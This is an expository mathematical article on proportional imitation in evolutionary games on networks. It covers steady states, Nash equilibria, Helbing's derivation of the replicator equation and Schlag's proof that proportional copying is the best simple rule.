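# Proportional imitation in games on networks: where it converges, when its steady states are not Nash equilibria, and when cooperation survives

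## The rule, the games and what counts as a steady state

Proportional imitation is a rule for how agents in a repeated game change their actions. After a round, an agent compares its payoff with that of one randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the agent copies the neighbour's action with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise it keeps its current action. The rule belongs to evolutionary game theory, which replaces perfectly rational players with agents who adjust by simple routines. Researchers in economics, statistical physics and control theory use the rule. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review of the field, credits the physicist Dirk Helbing with first showing that this kind of copying leads to the replicator equation, in which an action's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population average. The economist Karl Schlag later named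 the rule and proved it optimal for agents with limited information.

Most of the work on the rule addresses one of three questions: whether a population that follows it ever settles, whether some agent in a settled population could still earn more by acting differently, and when cooperators survive. The literature uses "settle" to mean three different things.

### Agents, payoffs and games

Each of $n$ agents occupies a node of a network. Agents that share a link are neighbours, and an agent's degree, $k$, is its number of neighbours. In each round, every agent either cooperates or defects, and plays a two-player game with each neighbour, using the same action against all of them. Its payoff for the round is the sum of its payoffs from those games, which is the usual convention. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, also list models in which the payoff comes from a single game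 between the two agents concerned, and models in which agents accumulate payoffs over time, with older rounds counting for less.

After agents receive their payoffs, all of them revise their actions at once in synchronous updating, while only one, chosen at random, does so in asynchronous updating. In *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games*, Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2014) instead let a tenth of the agents revise in each round.

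Four payoffs define the two-player game. Two cooperators each earn $R$ (the reward), and two defectors each earn $P$ (the punishment). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns $T$ (the temptation) and the cooperator earns $S$ (the sucker's payoff). Three orderings of these payoffs produce the games that matter most here. The example payoffs come from *Evolutionary game theory*.

| Game | Ordering | Example ($R, S, T, P$) | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
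|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | $T > R > P > S$ | 3, 0, 5, 1 | defect | defect |
| Snowdrift | $T > R > S > P$ | 3, 1, 5, 0 | defect | cooperate |
| Stag hunt | $R > T > P > S$ | 6, 1, 5, 2 | cooperate | defect |

The games are named after stories. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept quiet than if both confessed. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck at opposite ends of a blocked road. Each would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

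*On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) fixes $R = 1$ and $P = 0$, as is common, so that $S$ and $T$ alone describe the game. The prisoner's dilemma then has $T > 1$ and $S < 0$, the snowdrift game $T > 1$ and $S > 0$, and the stag hunt $T < 1$ and $S < 0$. The remaining combination, $T < 1$ and $S > 0$, is the harmony game, in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does. This choice of units is harmless when all agents have the same degree, but when degrees differ it can change who copies whom, because adding a constant to every payoff gives the most to the agents who play the most games.

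### Nash equilibrium and best response

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent could earn more by changing only its own action. An agent's best response is the action that would earn it the most if all the others repeated their last actions, so in a Nash equilibrium every agent is playing a best response.

On a network this comes down to counting neighbours. Suppose that $m$ of an agent's $k$ neighbours cooperate. With $R = 1$ and $P = 0$, cooperating earns $m + (k-m)S$ and defecting earns $mT$. Cooperating is better when

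$$m(1-T) + (k-m)S > 0.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma neither term can be positive, so defecting is always the best response, and universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium on any network without isolated agents. In the snowdrift game an agent should cooperate only if the cooperating share of its neighbours, $m/k$, lies below $S/(S+T-1)$. In the stag hunt it should cooperate only if that share lies above the same expression.

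Best response can also serve as an update rule, but it requires the agent to know the game's payoffs and what every neighbour did. A proportional imitator needs to know only its own action and earnings and those of one neighbour, so it can follow the rule without knowing what game it is playing.

### The rule as a formula

Agent $i$ picks a neighbour $j$, its role model, with equal probability $1/k_i$ for each of its $k_i$ neighbours. Write $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ for what the two earned in the last round. Agent $i$ then adopts $j$'s action with probability

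$$p = \begin{cases} (\pi_j - \pi_i)/\Phi & \text{if } \pi_j > \pi_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\Phi$ keeps $p$ from exceeding 1. Both *Evolutionary game theory* and Cooper and colleagues set it to the larger of the two agents' degrees times the widest payoff gap possible in a single game, $\max(1,T) - \min(0,S)$. On a network with unequal degrees, $\Phi$ therefore varies from link to link, and a given payoff difference is less likely to make an agent switch if either agent has many neighbours. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026), which combines payoff-based copying with conformity, instead divides by the largest possible payoff difference between an agent and any of its neighbours. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses one value for the whole population. The choice of $\Phi$ affects how fast agents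 switch and, with unequal degrees, can affect which outcome is more likely, but it does not change which switches are possible.

For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with $T = 1.4$ and $S = -0.2$, on a network where everybody has four neighbours, $\Phi = 4 \times (1.4 + 0.2) = 6.4$. A cooperator with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours earns $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$. One of the defectors has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4.2. The other has this cooperator as its only cooperating neighbour and earns 1.4. If the cooperator compares itself with the richer defector, it switches with probability $(4.2 - 1.6)/6.4 \approx 0.41$. If it compares itself with anyone else, it keeps cooperating, because the poorer defector earned less than it did and the other two neighbours also cooperate. It picks the richer defector one time in four, so it defects next round with probability about 0.10.

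If the poorer defector looks at the cooperator, who earned 0.2 more, it copies cooperation with probability $0.2/6.4 \approx 0.03$. If it switches and nobody else does, its payoff falls from 1.4 to $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The cooperator earned more because of its neighbours, and copying its action doesn't give the defector the same neighbours.

The rival rules give the same cooperator quite different prospects:

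- Under copying the best neighbour, the agent adopts the action of its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did, so here it defects for certain (a cooperator with four neighbours can earn at most 4).
- Under copying anyone better, the agent picks one neighbour at random and copies whenever that neighbour earned more, however small the difference, which makes the probability of defecting 0.25.
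- Under the Fermi rule, the agent copies a random neighbour with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)})$, a smooth S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 0 or 1; with $\beta = 1$ it would copy the richer defector with probability 0.93 and the poorer one with probability 0.45, for a total of about 0.35.
- Under best response, the agent ignores what its neighbours earned and compares its own 1.6 with the 2.8 that defecting would have brought, so it defects for certain.

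*From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) treats copying the highest earner as a model of success-biased social learning. In the Fermi rule, the parameter $\beta$, which *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) calls the choice intensity, sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. When $\beta$ is near zero, every copying probability is close to one half. The Fermi rule is the only one of the three listed imitation rules under which an agent may copy someone who earned less, and this strongly affects where a population can come to rest.

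### Why agreement is permanent

An imitator can only take up an action that a neighbour is already using, so both consensus states, in which everybody cooperates or everybody defects, are permanent under any of the imitation rules above. *Evolutionary network games* (Cimini, 2017) adds a small probability of copying a neighbour who did no better, but the population still cannot leave a consensus state, because every neighbour uses the same action. A lost action can return only through something other than imitation, such as an agent trying an action at random.

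None of this depends on whether the consensus is a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt both consensus states are. In the prisoner's dilemma universal defection is one, but universal cooperation is not, since any single agent would gain by defecting. In the snowdrift game neither is: among cooperators it pays to defect, and among defectors it pays to cooperate. Imitation holds the population in place all the same. (The best-shot game, a model of a local public good in which one contributor per neighbourhood is enough, has the same feature, and imitation leads there to universal defection.)

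### Frozen mixtures

Can cooperators and defectors also coexist without anybody ever switching again? The exact condition follows from the formula. Consider a link between a cooperator and a defector. If the defector earned more, there is a positive probability that the cooperator looks at it and copies it. If the cooperator earned more, the defector may copy the cooperator. Only when the two earned exactly the same is the copying probability zero in both directions. Links between agents with the same action are irrelevant, because copying along them changes nothing. So a mixed state is frozen if and only if

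$$\pi_i = \pi_j \quad \text{for every link joining agents with different actions.}$$

The argument holds for any $\Phi$, any network and any order of updating that gives each agent its turn. The rule of copying any neighbour with a higher payoff has exactly the same frozen states. The rule of copying the neighbour with the highest payoff has more, because an agent keeps its action if that neighbour already plays it, even when another neighbour playing a different action also earns more than the agent. The Fermi rule has none on a connected network, because an agent copies a neighbour with an equal payoff with probability one half.

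The simplest example is the ring, where each agent has two neighbours. At the border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, the last cooperator earns $1 + S$ and the first defector earns $T$, so the border is frozen if $T = S + 1$. Cooper and colleagues prove that under this condition, a ring with a random start very probably freezes within a number of rounds that grows only as the logarithm of $n$, with both actions present in blocks of at least two. The condition is restrictive, because even a small change in $T$ breaks the tie.

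The condition compares what two different agents earned, whereas Nash equilibrium compares what one agent earned with what that same agent would have earned by acting differently. The two comparisons are logically separate, and a frozen state on the ring may or may not be a Nash equilibrium. In a snowdrift game with $S = 0.5$ and $T = 1.5$, agents at the borders are indifferent between the two actions, but a cooperator inside a block earns 2 and would earn 3 by defecting, while a defector inside a block earns nothing and would earn 1 by cooperating. The frozen state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium if any block has an interior. In a stag hunt with $S = -0.5$ and $T = 0.5$, the same arrangement of blocks is also frozen and agents at the borders are still indifferent, but everybody inside a block would lose by switching, so the state is a Nash equilibrium.

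When degrees differ, even a prisoner's dilemma can have a steady state with cooperators. With $T = 1.4$ and $S = -0.2$ as before, suppose one defector has two cooperating neighbours, each linked to three more cooperators who have no other links. The defector earns $2 \times 1.4 = 2.8$, and each of its neighbours earns $3 - 0.2 = 2.8$. Because these payoffs are equal, no agent switches, and eight of the nine agents cooperate forever, although each of the eight would earn more by defecting.

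A Nash equilibrium can also fail to be a steady state. Suppose two agents play the snowdrift game with $S = 0.5$ and $T = 1.5$, one cooperating and one defecting. This is a Nash equilibrium because the cooperator would fall from 0.5 to 0 by defecting, and the defector from 1.5 to 1 by cooperating. But the cooperator sees that its neighbour earned more, and copies it with probability $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$ each time it revises. Eventually both defect, and they earn nothing from then on.

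### Rest points and long-lived levels

Cimini and colleagues observe that a stationary state under proportional imitation need not be a Nash equilibrium, except on the complete graph, where everybody is everybody's neighbour. This exception holds only as an approximation for large populations, and only away from the consensus states. Take the snowdrift game with $S = 0.5$ and $T = 1.5$ among ten agents who all play each other. With four cooperators, everybody earns 6, so the population is frozen, but a defector who switched would earn 6.5. The Nash equilibrium has five cooperators, and imitation leads away from it because the defectors there earn 7.5 and the cooperators 6.5. A defector who switches at the frozen state gains $1 - S$ in total regardless of population size, so the gain per game soon becomes negligible as the population grows.

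For large populations, theorists usually drop the individual agents and write an equation for the average change in the cooperating share $x$. On networks other than the complete graph this generally takes a mean-field approximation, which treats each agent's neighbours as random draws from the population instead of tracking the actual links. For the 2×2 games the equation has the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} \propto x(1-x)\,[\,S - (S+T-1)x\,].$$

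A rest point is a value of $x$ at which the right-hand side is zero. The two consensus states are always rest points because the right-hand side contains the factor $x(1-x)$. The snowdrift game has a third rest point at $x = S/(S+T-1)$, which is one half here, and the population moves towards it from either side. A rest point describes only an average, so agents on a real network may keep switching in both directions at equal rates while the share stays constant. This differs from a frozen state, in which no agent switches.

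With an eleventh agent in the snowdrift population, payoffs would be equal at 4.5 cooperators, which is impossible, so no mixed state is frozen. When there are four cooperators, they earn more than defectors, who copy them. When there are five, defectors earn more and cooperators copy them, so the number of cooperators hovers around 4.5. If everybody revises at once, the population can still reach consensus, but it reaches universal defection only if all the remaining cooperators switch in a single round. From five cooperators, that has probability $0.02^5$, about three in a billion. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that on the complete graph, the number of cooperators in the snowdrift game quickly reaches a band around the balance point, $(nS-1)/(S+T-1)$. It freezes at the balance point if that is an integer, and otherwise the population reaches consensus only after a time exponential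 in $n$. This long-lived level in a finite population is the third kind of steady state.

The order of updating matters here. If the eleven agents revise one at a time, the number of cooperators moves between four and five forever, because under proportional imitation nobody copies a role model who is worse off. This case and every frozen mixture are among the exceptions to Szabó and Fáth's claim that all imitation rules can reach a consensus state sooner or later in a finite population. The claim is true of the Fermi rule.

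Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from simulations summarized by a single number. *Evolutionary game theory*, for instance, simulates 10,000 agents for 10,000 time steps and reports the share of cooperators, averaged over the last 1,000 steps and over 100 runs. A share of one half could mean that every run froze with half the agents cooperating, that every run kept fluctuating around one half, or that 50 runs ended with everyone cooperating and 50 with everyone defecting.

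## 1992–1998: the replicator equation derived from copying

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the replicator equation in biology in 1978 to describe populations in which types with above-average payoffs leave more offspring. Social scientists then used the same equation for people choosing among strategies, although people can change strategies without births or deaths. In *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, Helbing therefore looked for assumptions about individual decisions that would imply the equation.

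The usual justification in social science came close to assuming the result. Helbing (1998), in *A stochastic behavioral model and a ‘microscopic’ foundation of evolutionary game theory*, calls it the "macroscopic" derivation. It starts by assuming the growth law itself. Write $p_x$ for the share of agents who use action $x$, $E_x$ for their average payoff, and $\bar E = \sum_y p_y E_y$ for the population average. Then

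$$\frac{dp_x}{dt} = \nu\, p_x\,(E_x - \bar E),$$

where $\nu$ sets how often agents meet. Nothing in this explains why any individual would change its action.

### From copying to the equation

Helbing's agents have no network. There are $N$ of them, and any two are equally likely to meet. If $n_y$ agents use action $y$, and $A_{xy}$ is the payoff of $x$ against $y$, then the success of $x$ is $E_x = \sum_y A_{xy}\,n_y/N$. All users of an action have the same success, whereas on a network two cooperators may earn very different amounts. An agent that uses $y$ switches to $x$ at the rate

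$$n_x \cdot \frac{\nu}{N}\max(E_x - E_y,\,0).$$

The factor $n_x$ counts the role models the agent could meet, and the rest is proportional imitation.

Helbing writes copying like a chemical reaction, $y + x \to x + x$. Helbing's *Interrelations between Stochastic Equations for Systems with Pair Interactions* (1991) derives equations for any system whose parts change state in pairs, such as molecules that bind and separate. Helbing later cited the published version, from 1992, as the origin of the rule. Besides copying, Helbing's *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions* allows for avoidance, where an agent drops an action because the other agent uses it, and compromise, where an agent moves to a third action. The replicator equation follows only if neither happens.

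The derivation starts from the fact that agents switch at random, so the model can give only the probability $P(\vec n, t)$ of each configuration $\vec n$, a list of how many agents use each action. The master equation keeps account of these probabilities:

$$\frac{dP(\vec n)}{dt} = \sum_{\vec n'}\left[P(\vec n')\,W(\vec n' \to \vec n) - P(\vec n)\,W(\vec n \to \vec n')\right].$$

Here $W$ is the rate at which the population moves from one configuration to another. Moves into a configuration raise its probability, and moves out lower it.

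Multiplying this equation by $n_x$ and summing over all configurations gives the rate of change of the average number of users of $x$. The result is exact, but it contains averages of products such as $n_x n_y$, which the average numbers alone do not determine. Helbing replaces the average of each product with the product of the averages. This approximation is good as long as the probability is concentrated on a narrow range of configurations. It gives the mean-value equation

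$$\frac{dp_x}{dt} = \nu \sum_y p_x p_y\left[\max(E_x - E_y, 0) - \max(E_y - E_x, 0)\right],$$

in which the first term in the bracket represents agents who take up $x$ and the second represents agents who give it up.

For any number $d$, $\max(d,0) - \max(-d,0) = d$, because one of the two terms is always zero. The bracket is therefore $E_x - E_y$. Since the shares add up to one, $\sum_y p_y(E_x - E_y) = E_x - \bar E$, which gives the replicator equation.

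In the snowdrift game with $S = 0.5$ and $T = 1.5$, if a fifth of the agents cooperate, cooperators average $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ and defectors average $0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.3$. Only defectors have a reason to copy, so the cooperating share grows at the rate $\nu \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.048\nu$. It stops growing at one half, where both actions earn 0.75.

This argument depends only on the difference between the two flows, so other copying rules lead to the same equation. Helbing gives a family of them, with the copying rate $C + (\nu/N)[\lambda E_x - (1-\lambda)E_y]$ for any $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ agents react only to the role model's success, and with $\lambda = 0$ only to their own. Helbing objects that under these rules agents sometimes copy someone who is doing worse, and that the rate can become negative if $C$ is too small. Helbing also cites Karl Schlag's proof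 that proportional imitation is the best learning rule. A population that follows the replicator equation may be using any of several rules, and the differences between them appear only when the population is finite.

### How a convention forms

Helbing applied the model to conventions. Two pedestrians walking towards each other have to both step to their right or both to their left, and neither side is better in itself. Buyers choosing between VHS and Betamax video systems faced a similar problem, because they wanted to exchange tapes with other owners. In the model, an agent earns $A + B$ when it meets someone who uses the same option and $B$ otherwise, with $A > 0$. Agents also switch options spontaneously, by trial and error, at a rate $W$.

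Let $p$ be the share that uses the first option. The difference in success is $E_1 - E_2 = A(2p-1)$, so copying contributes $\nu A\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$ to the growth of $p$. Spontaneous switching contributes $W(1-p) - Wp$, which pulls the share back towards one half. Together,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (2p-1)\left[\nu A\,p(1-p) - W\right].$$

The even split is always a rest point. Any other rest point needs $p(1-p) = W/(\nu A)$, which has the solutions

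$$p = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{\kappa}}{2}, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{4W}{\nu A}.$$

With $\nu A = 1$ and $W = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is 0.6 and the steady shares are about 0.89 and 0.11. Doubling the switching rate to 0.2 shrinks the majority to 0.72. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, only the even split remains once $W$ exceeds 0.25. Below that threshold the even split is unstable, and if either option gains a small lead, its share grows until it reaches the larger steady share. Which option gains the majority depends on the starting point and chance, even though the two are equally good.

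### When the averaged equation fails

The averaged equation is deterministic, so Helbing checked how long it stays close to the exact mean. The exact mean is the average over many copies of the population that all start alike, each with its own random switches. Helbing measured the spread of the copies by the relative variance, which is the variance of $n_x$ across the copies divided by the square of its mean.

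In Helbing's numerical work, the averaged equation begins to drift from the exact mean once the relative variance for any action passes about 0.04, or a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. A corrected equation holds until about 0.12, or a standard deviation of roughly 35% of the mean. (One passage in the 1998 paper gives 0.12 as the limit for the standard deviation, but in the formulas it is the limit for the relative variance.) For comparison, if 40 agents each chose between two options by tossing a coin, the relative variance would be 0.025.

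The correction is half the variance times the second derivative of the averaged equation's right-hand side. For the convention model with $\nu A = 1$ it is $3v(1-2p)$, where $v$ is the variance of the share across copies, so any spread slows the growth of the majority's average share. With $W = 0.1$, a mean share of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged equation gives a growth rate of 0.028 and the corrected one gives 0.022. Using the correction also requires calculating how the variance changes, and the equation for that is itself an approximation.

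The failure is worst when the population can settle near either of two conventions. If many copies start with 55% of agents using the first option, the averaged equation takes that share to 0.89. But in a small population, the first option loses its early lead by chance in some copies, and its share ends up near 0.11. If this happens in a quarter of them, the exact mean is about 0.69, a share at which hardly any individual copy stays. Given enough time, every copy occasionally crosses from one convention to the other, so the exact mean returns to one half whatever the starting share. With half of the copies near each convention, the relative variance is about $\kappa$, or 0.6 in this example. A larger population delays this outcome, possibly for an extremely long time, but does not reduce the final spread.

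In one of Helbing's calculations for the two-sided case, the averaged equation becomes unreliable after one unit of time and the corrected equation after three. Helbing is inconsistent about how useful the corrected equation is after that. He calls it useless once the distribution has more than one peak, but also writes that it still describes the long-run average properly. The inconsistency matters little here because the long-run average in a symmetric model is one half.

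When $N$ is large, the averaged equation also describes the most probable course of a single population, even when the spread is large. For someone interested in one society's convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, this is more informative than an average over societies with different conventions. *Mean Dynamics*, a textbook chapter by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), gives the conditions under which such equations approximate simulated populations well: a finite time span, many agents, and a low probability that any given agent revises in a given round.

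### Rest points, Nash equilibria and cycles

Where does the replicator equation lead? For a large population, a Nash equilibrium is a mix of actions in which no action, used or unused, would earn more than the ones in use. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey how these equilibria relate to the equation's rest points:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. All the actions in use earn the same there, so copying has no payoff difference to work on.
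- Every consensus state is a rest point too, whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, where "stable" means that paths starting close enough to it stay close. If some unused action would earn more, others would copy the first few agents to try it, and the population would move away.
- If a path starts with all actions present and converges to a single point, that point is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise some action would be dying out while earning more than average, which the equation rules out.

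None of these statements holds in reverse. In the prisoner's dilemma, universal cooperation is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium, and any small group of defectors takes over. In the stag hunt, the mixed state at which both actions earn the same is a Nash equilibrium but is unstable, and a small deviation leads the population to one consensus or the other. With spontaneous switching, even a stable state need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the convention model, the split of 0.89 to 0.11 is stable, but anyone in the minority would earn more by joining the majority.

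With two actions, the share playing either one only rises, only falls or stays constant, so it always converges. If both actions are present at the start, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (2017) claims more broadly that, with infinitely many agents, proportional imitation converges to the Nash equilibria. The claim can fail with three actions, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample.

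Let a winner earn $b$, let a loser lose $a$, and let a tie pay nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is the even split, with a third of the agents using each action. Follow the product of the three shares, $Q = p_1p_2p_3$, which is largest at the even split and zero when an action is missing. With $\nu = 1$, the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{1}{Q}\frac{dQ}{dt} = (b-a)\left[1 - 3(p_1p_2 + p_2p_3 + p_3p_1)\right].$$

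The bracket is zero at the even split and positive everywhere else, so the sign of $b - a$ determines whether $Q$ rises or falls. If a win adds more than a loss takes away, $Q$ rises and the population spirals in to the Nash equilibrium. If the two are equal, $Q$ stays constant and the population circles the equilibrium on a closed path set by its starting point. If a loss takes away more than a win adds, the population spirals outwards and passes ever closer to all-rock, all-paper and all-scissors in turn, without settling at any of them, and the shares averaged over time do not settle either. Hofbauer and Sigmund illustrate this case with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.55$.

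A finite population of imitators can't keep spiralling outwards, because eventually one action disappears and copying cannot bring it back. If scissors disappears first, paper earns more than rock from then on and takes over completely, although anyone who tried scissors would win every game.

The game with $a > b$ also ends in a cycle under best response, so cycles are not unique to copying. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that every reasonable adjustment process fails to reach a Nash equilibrium in some games. With four actions, the replicator equation can produce chaos.

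### Payoffs from a single round

Helbing's agents compare average payoffs, which they know from long experience or from talking to each other. Real agents may know only the payoffs from the last round, which depend heavily on who happened to meet whom. Fontanari proves in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (*EPL*, 2024) that comparing these single-round payoffs still leads to the replicator equation.

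In this model, every agent plays one game with a randomly chosen opponent. A randomly chosen agent then applies proportional imitation to another agent, usually not the opponent it just played. Fontanari lists the ten ways an agent can end up using a given action after this step, adds up their probabilities, and lets the population grow without limit, so that the probabilities become shares of the population by the law of large numbers. Fontanari calls the proof "admittedly non-rigorous".

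It works because the difference between the two flows is linear in payoffs, so good and bad luck average out. Consider the prisoner's dilemma with $T = 1.4$ and $S = -0.2$ when half the population cooperates. If a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, four cases are equally likely:

| Cooperator earned | Defector earned | Who may copy | Payoff difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | cooperator | 0.4 |
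| 1 | 0 | defector | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | 1.4 | cooperator | 1.6 |
| −0.2 | 0 | cooperator | 0.2 |

The average pull towards defection is $(0.4 + 1.6 + 0.2)/4 = 0.55$, and the pull towards cooperation is $1.0/4 = 0.25$. The net pull is 0.30, which equals the gap between the average payoffs of 0.7 and 0.4. But total switching is proportional to 0.80 instead of 0.30, because many agents now switch to cooperation, which has the lower average payoff, and extra switches to defection offset them. The averaged equation is the same, but a finite population fluctuates more.

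Those fluctuations can change the final outcome. The ten snowdrift players who stopped switching at four cooperators were comparing their total payoffs over all their games. If each player instead compares the payoff from one randomly drawn game, a cooperator always has some chance of switching, because a defector may have met a cooperator and earned $T = 1.5$. The last defector never switches, because it can meet only cooperators and so earns 1.5 every time. The ten players therefore all end up defecting eventually. Fontanari points to games, such as a majority vote among several players, in which both actions have the same average payoff at every mix, so that agents who compare single rounds keep switching even though agents who compare averages would never switch.

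Fontanari presents the result as an improvement on a 2005 derivation by Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, whose agents compare average payoffs and sometimes copy a worse-off role model. Helbing had already excluded copying the worse-off, so Fontanari's advance over Helbing is that agents compare payoffs from a single round. *Agent-based models vs ODE models*, a chapter in the same textbook as *Mean Dynamics*, credits the single-game result to an earlier paper, published in 2019 by Izquierdo and colleagues. Fontanari's proof is simpler and extends to games with more than two players.

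Rules that are not linear in the payoff difference, such as the Fermi rule, do not lead to the replicator equation, as Fontanari also points out. *Mean Dynamics* gives an example in which such a rule can reverse the outcome. Two agents earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Suppose that 35% of a large population uses B. The average payoffs are 0.70 for B and 0.65 for A, so under proportional imitation B spreads to everyone. Now suppose instead that agents copy anyone who earned more than they did in a single game. A user of B out-earns a user of A whenever it has met another user of B, which has probability 0.35. A user of A out-earns a user of B when both have met users of A, which has probability $0.65^2 \approx 0.42$, so B dies out. If the same agents compared average payoffs, B would again spread to everyone, so under this rule the outcome depends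 on which payoffs agents compare, even in an infinite population.

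## 1996–2002: the case that proportional copying is the best simple rule

Several copying rules lead to the replicator equation, so Helbing's derivation gives an agent no reason to prefer one over another. Schlag (1996) supplies a reason in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* by asking which rule an agent should choose if it has no memory and knows almost nothing about its situation.

In Schlag's model, $N$ agents repeatedly choose from a finite set of actions. Each action pays a random amount between a known minimum $\alpha$ and a known maximum $\omega$. The probabilities are the same for everyone and never change, but the agents don't know them. This is a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in statistics and computer science. After each round, an agent sees the action and payoff of one other agent. It chooses its next action using only that observation and its own last action and payoff,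 so it can never work out what an action pays on average. The agents don't play a game with each other, because no agent's choice affects another's payoff.

Schlag considers a newcomer who replaces a random member of the population, inherits that member's last action and then applies a rule once. Schlag calls the rule improving if it never lowers the newcomer's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions and whatever the others are doing. Schlag also considers a planner who prescribes one rule to everybody and wants the population's average payoff never to fall in expectation. The same rules meet both standards, because a random newcomer's expected gain equals the population's average gain.

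This is a worst-case standard, so a rule that does very well under most payoff distributions fails if it loses even a little under one of them.

### A lucky payoff against a certain one

Suppose action 1 always yields a payoff of 0.3, while action 2 yields 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Action 2 is better because its average payoff is 0.4.

Now suppose every agent copies anyone who earned a higher payoff. A user of action 1 who observes a user of action 2 switches if that agent's gamble won, which has probability 0.4. A user of action 2 who observes a user of action 1 switches if its own gamble failed, which has probability 0.6. More agents therefore leave action 2, the better action, than join it, and in a large population action 1 takes over completely.

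Under proportional imitation with $\Phi = 1$, the user of action 1 switches with probability $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$, and the user of action 2 with probability $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. Action 2, the better action, spreads because it wins less often than it loses but by a much larger payoff difference.

Copying anyone who earned more works if luck affects all actions alike, as Schlag also shows. Suppose instead that action 1 pays 0 or 0.6 with equal probability and action 2 pays 0.1 or 0.7, so the averages are again 0.3 and 0.4. Agents who copy anyone who earned more then switch to action 2 with probability 0.75 and away from it with probability 0.25. The net flow is 0.50, five times what proportional imitation produces. An agent who knew it faced this kind of luck should copy anyone who earned more, so the case for proportional imitation depends on the agent not knowing what kind of luck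 it faces.

### Why net switching has to be linear

Let $F_{ij}(x,y)$ be the probability that an agent who used action $i$ and earned $x$ switches to action $j$ after seeing a user of $j$ earn $y$. Schlag's theorem is that a rule is improving if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Agents only imitate. Each one either keeps its action or takes up the action it observed.
- For every pair of actions there is a constant $\sigma_{ij} = \sigma_{ji} \geq 0$ such that, for all payoffs $x$ and $y$,

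$$F_{ij}(x,y) - F_{ji}(y,x) = \sigma_{ij}\,(y - x).$$

Imitation is necessary because an action the agent did not observe might always yield the minimum payoff $\alpha$, and the rule has to be safe even then.

The left-hand side of the equation is the net switching from $i$ to $j$ when a user of each action observes the other user. Linearity is enough to ensure that expected net switching never favours the worse action, because good and bad luck average out, as in Fontanari's proof. Expected net switching is $\sigma_{ij}(\pi_j - \pi_i)$, where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are now the expected payoffs of the two actions.

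The harder half of the proof shows that nothing except linearity will do. Let action $i$ pay $x$ for certain, and let action $j$ pay $y < x$ with probability $\lambda$ and $z > x$ otherwise. Write $g(x,y)$ for the net switching from $i$ to $j$ at those payoffs. On average it is

$$\lambda\, g(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\, g(x,z).$$

An improving rule needs this to be at least zero whenever $j$ has the higher mean and at most zero whenever $i$ does. As $\lambda$ increases, the advantage passes from $j$ to $i$ at $\lambda^* = (z-x)/(z-y)$, so average net switching must be exactly zero there. Substituting $\lambda^*$ gives

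$$\frac{g(x,y)}{y-x} = \frac{g(x,z)}{z-x}.$$

Net switching is therefore linear in the payoff difference, meaning that the rate per unit of difference is the same for a small loss as for a large gain.

In the example, $x = 0.3$, $y = 0$ and $z = 1$, so the two actions are equally good when the gamble fails with probability $\lambda^* = 0.7$. If agents copy anyone who did better, $g$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, and average net switching is $1 - 2\lambda$, which changes sign at $\lambda = 0.5$. Agents therefore drift to the worse action when $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. The Fermi rule can fail too. When $\lambda = 0.6$, it produces a net flow of about 0.05 towards the better action with $\beta = 1$, but 0.14 towards the worse one with $\beta = 10$.

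### Choosing among the improving rules

Many rules meet both conditions, including never switching and always copying the observed agent regardless of payoffs. Under those two rules, $\sigma_{ij}$ is zero and average payoffs stay constant in expectation. A rule needs a positive $\sigma_{ij}$ to raise expected payoffs, and a larger value raises them more, because when users of $i$ and $j$ observe each other, the expected gain is net switching times the gain per switch, or $\sigma_{ij}(\pi_j - \pi_i)^2$. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, $\sigma_{ij}$ cannot exceed $1/(\omega - \alpha)$. A rule that reaches this limit for all pairs of actions gains at least as much as any other improving rule in every situation. If payoffs had no known bounds, only rules with $\sigma_{ij} = 0$ would be improving.

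Proportional imitation with $\Phi = \omega - \alpha$ and the two extremes of Helbing's family of copying rules all reach the limit. Under proportional reviewing, an agent looks only at its own payoff $x$ and copies whomever it observed with probability $(\omega - x)/(\omega - \alpha)$. Under proportional observation, which *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) calls imitation of success, it looks only at the role model's payoff $y$ and copies with probability $(y-\alpha)/(\omega-\alpha)$.

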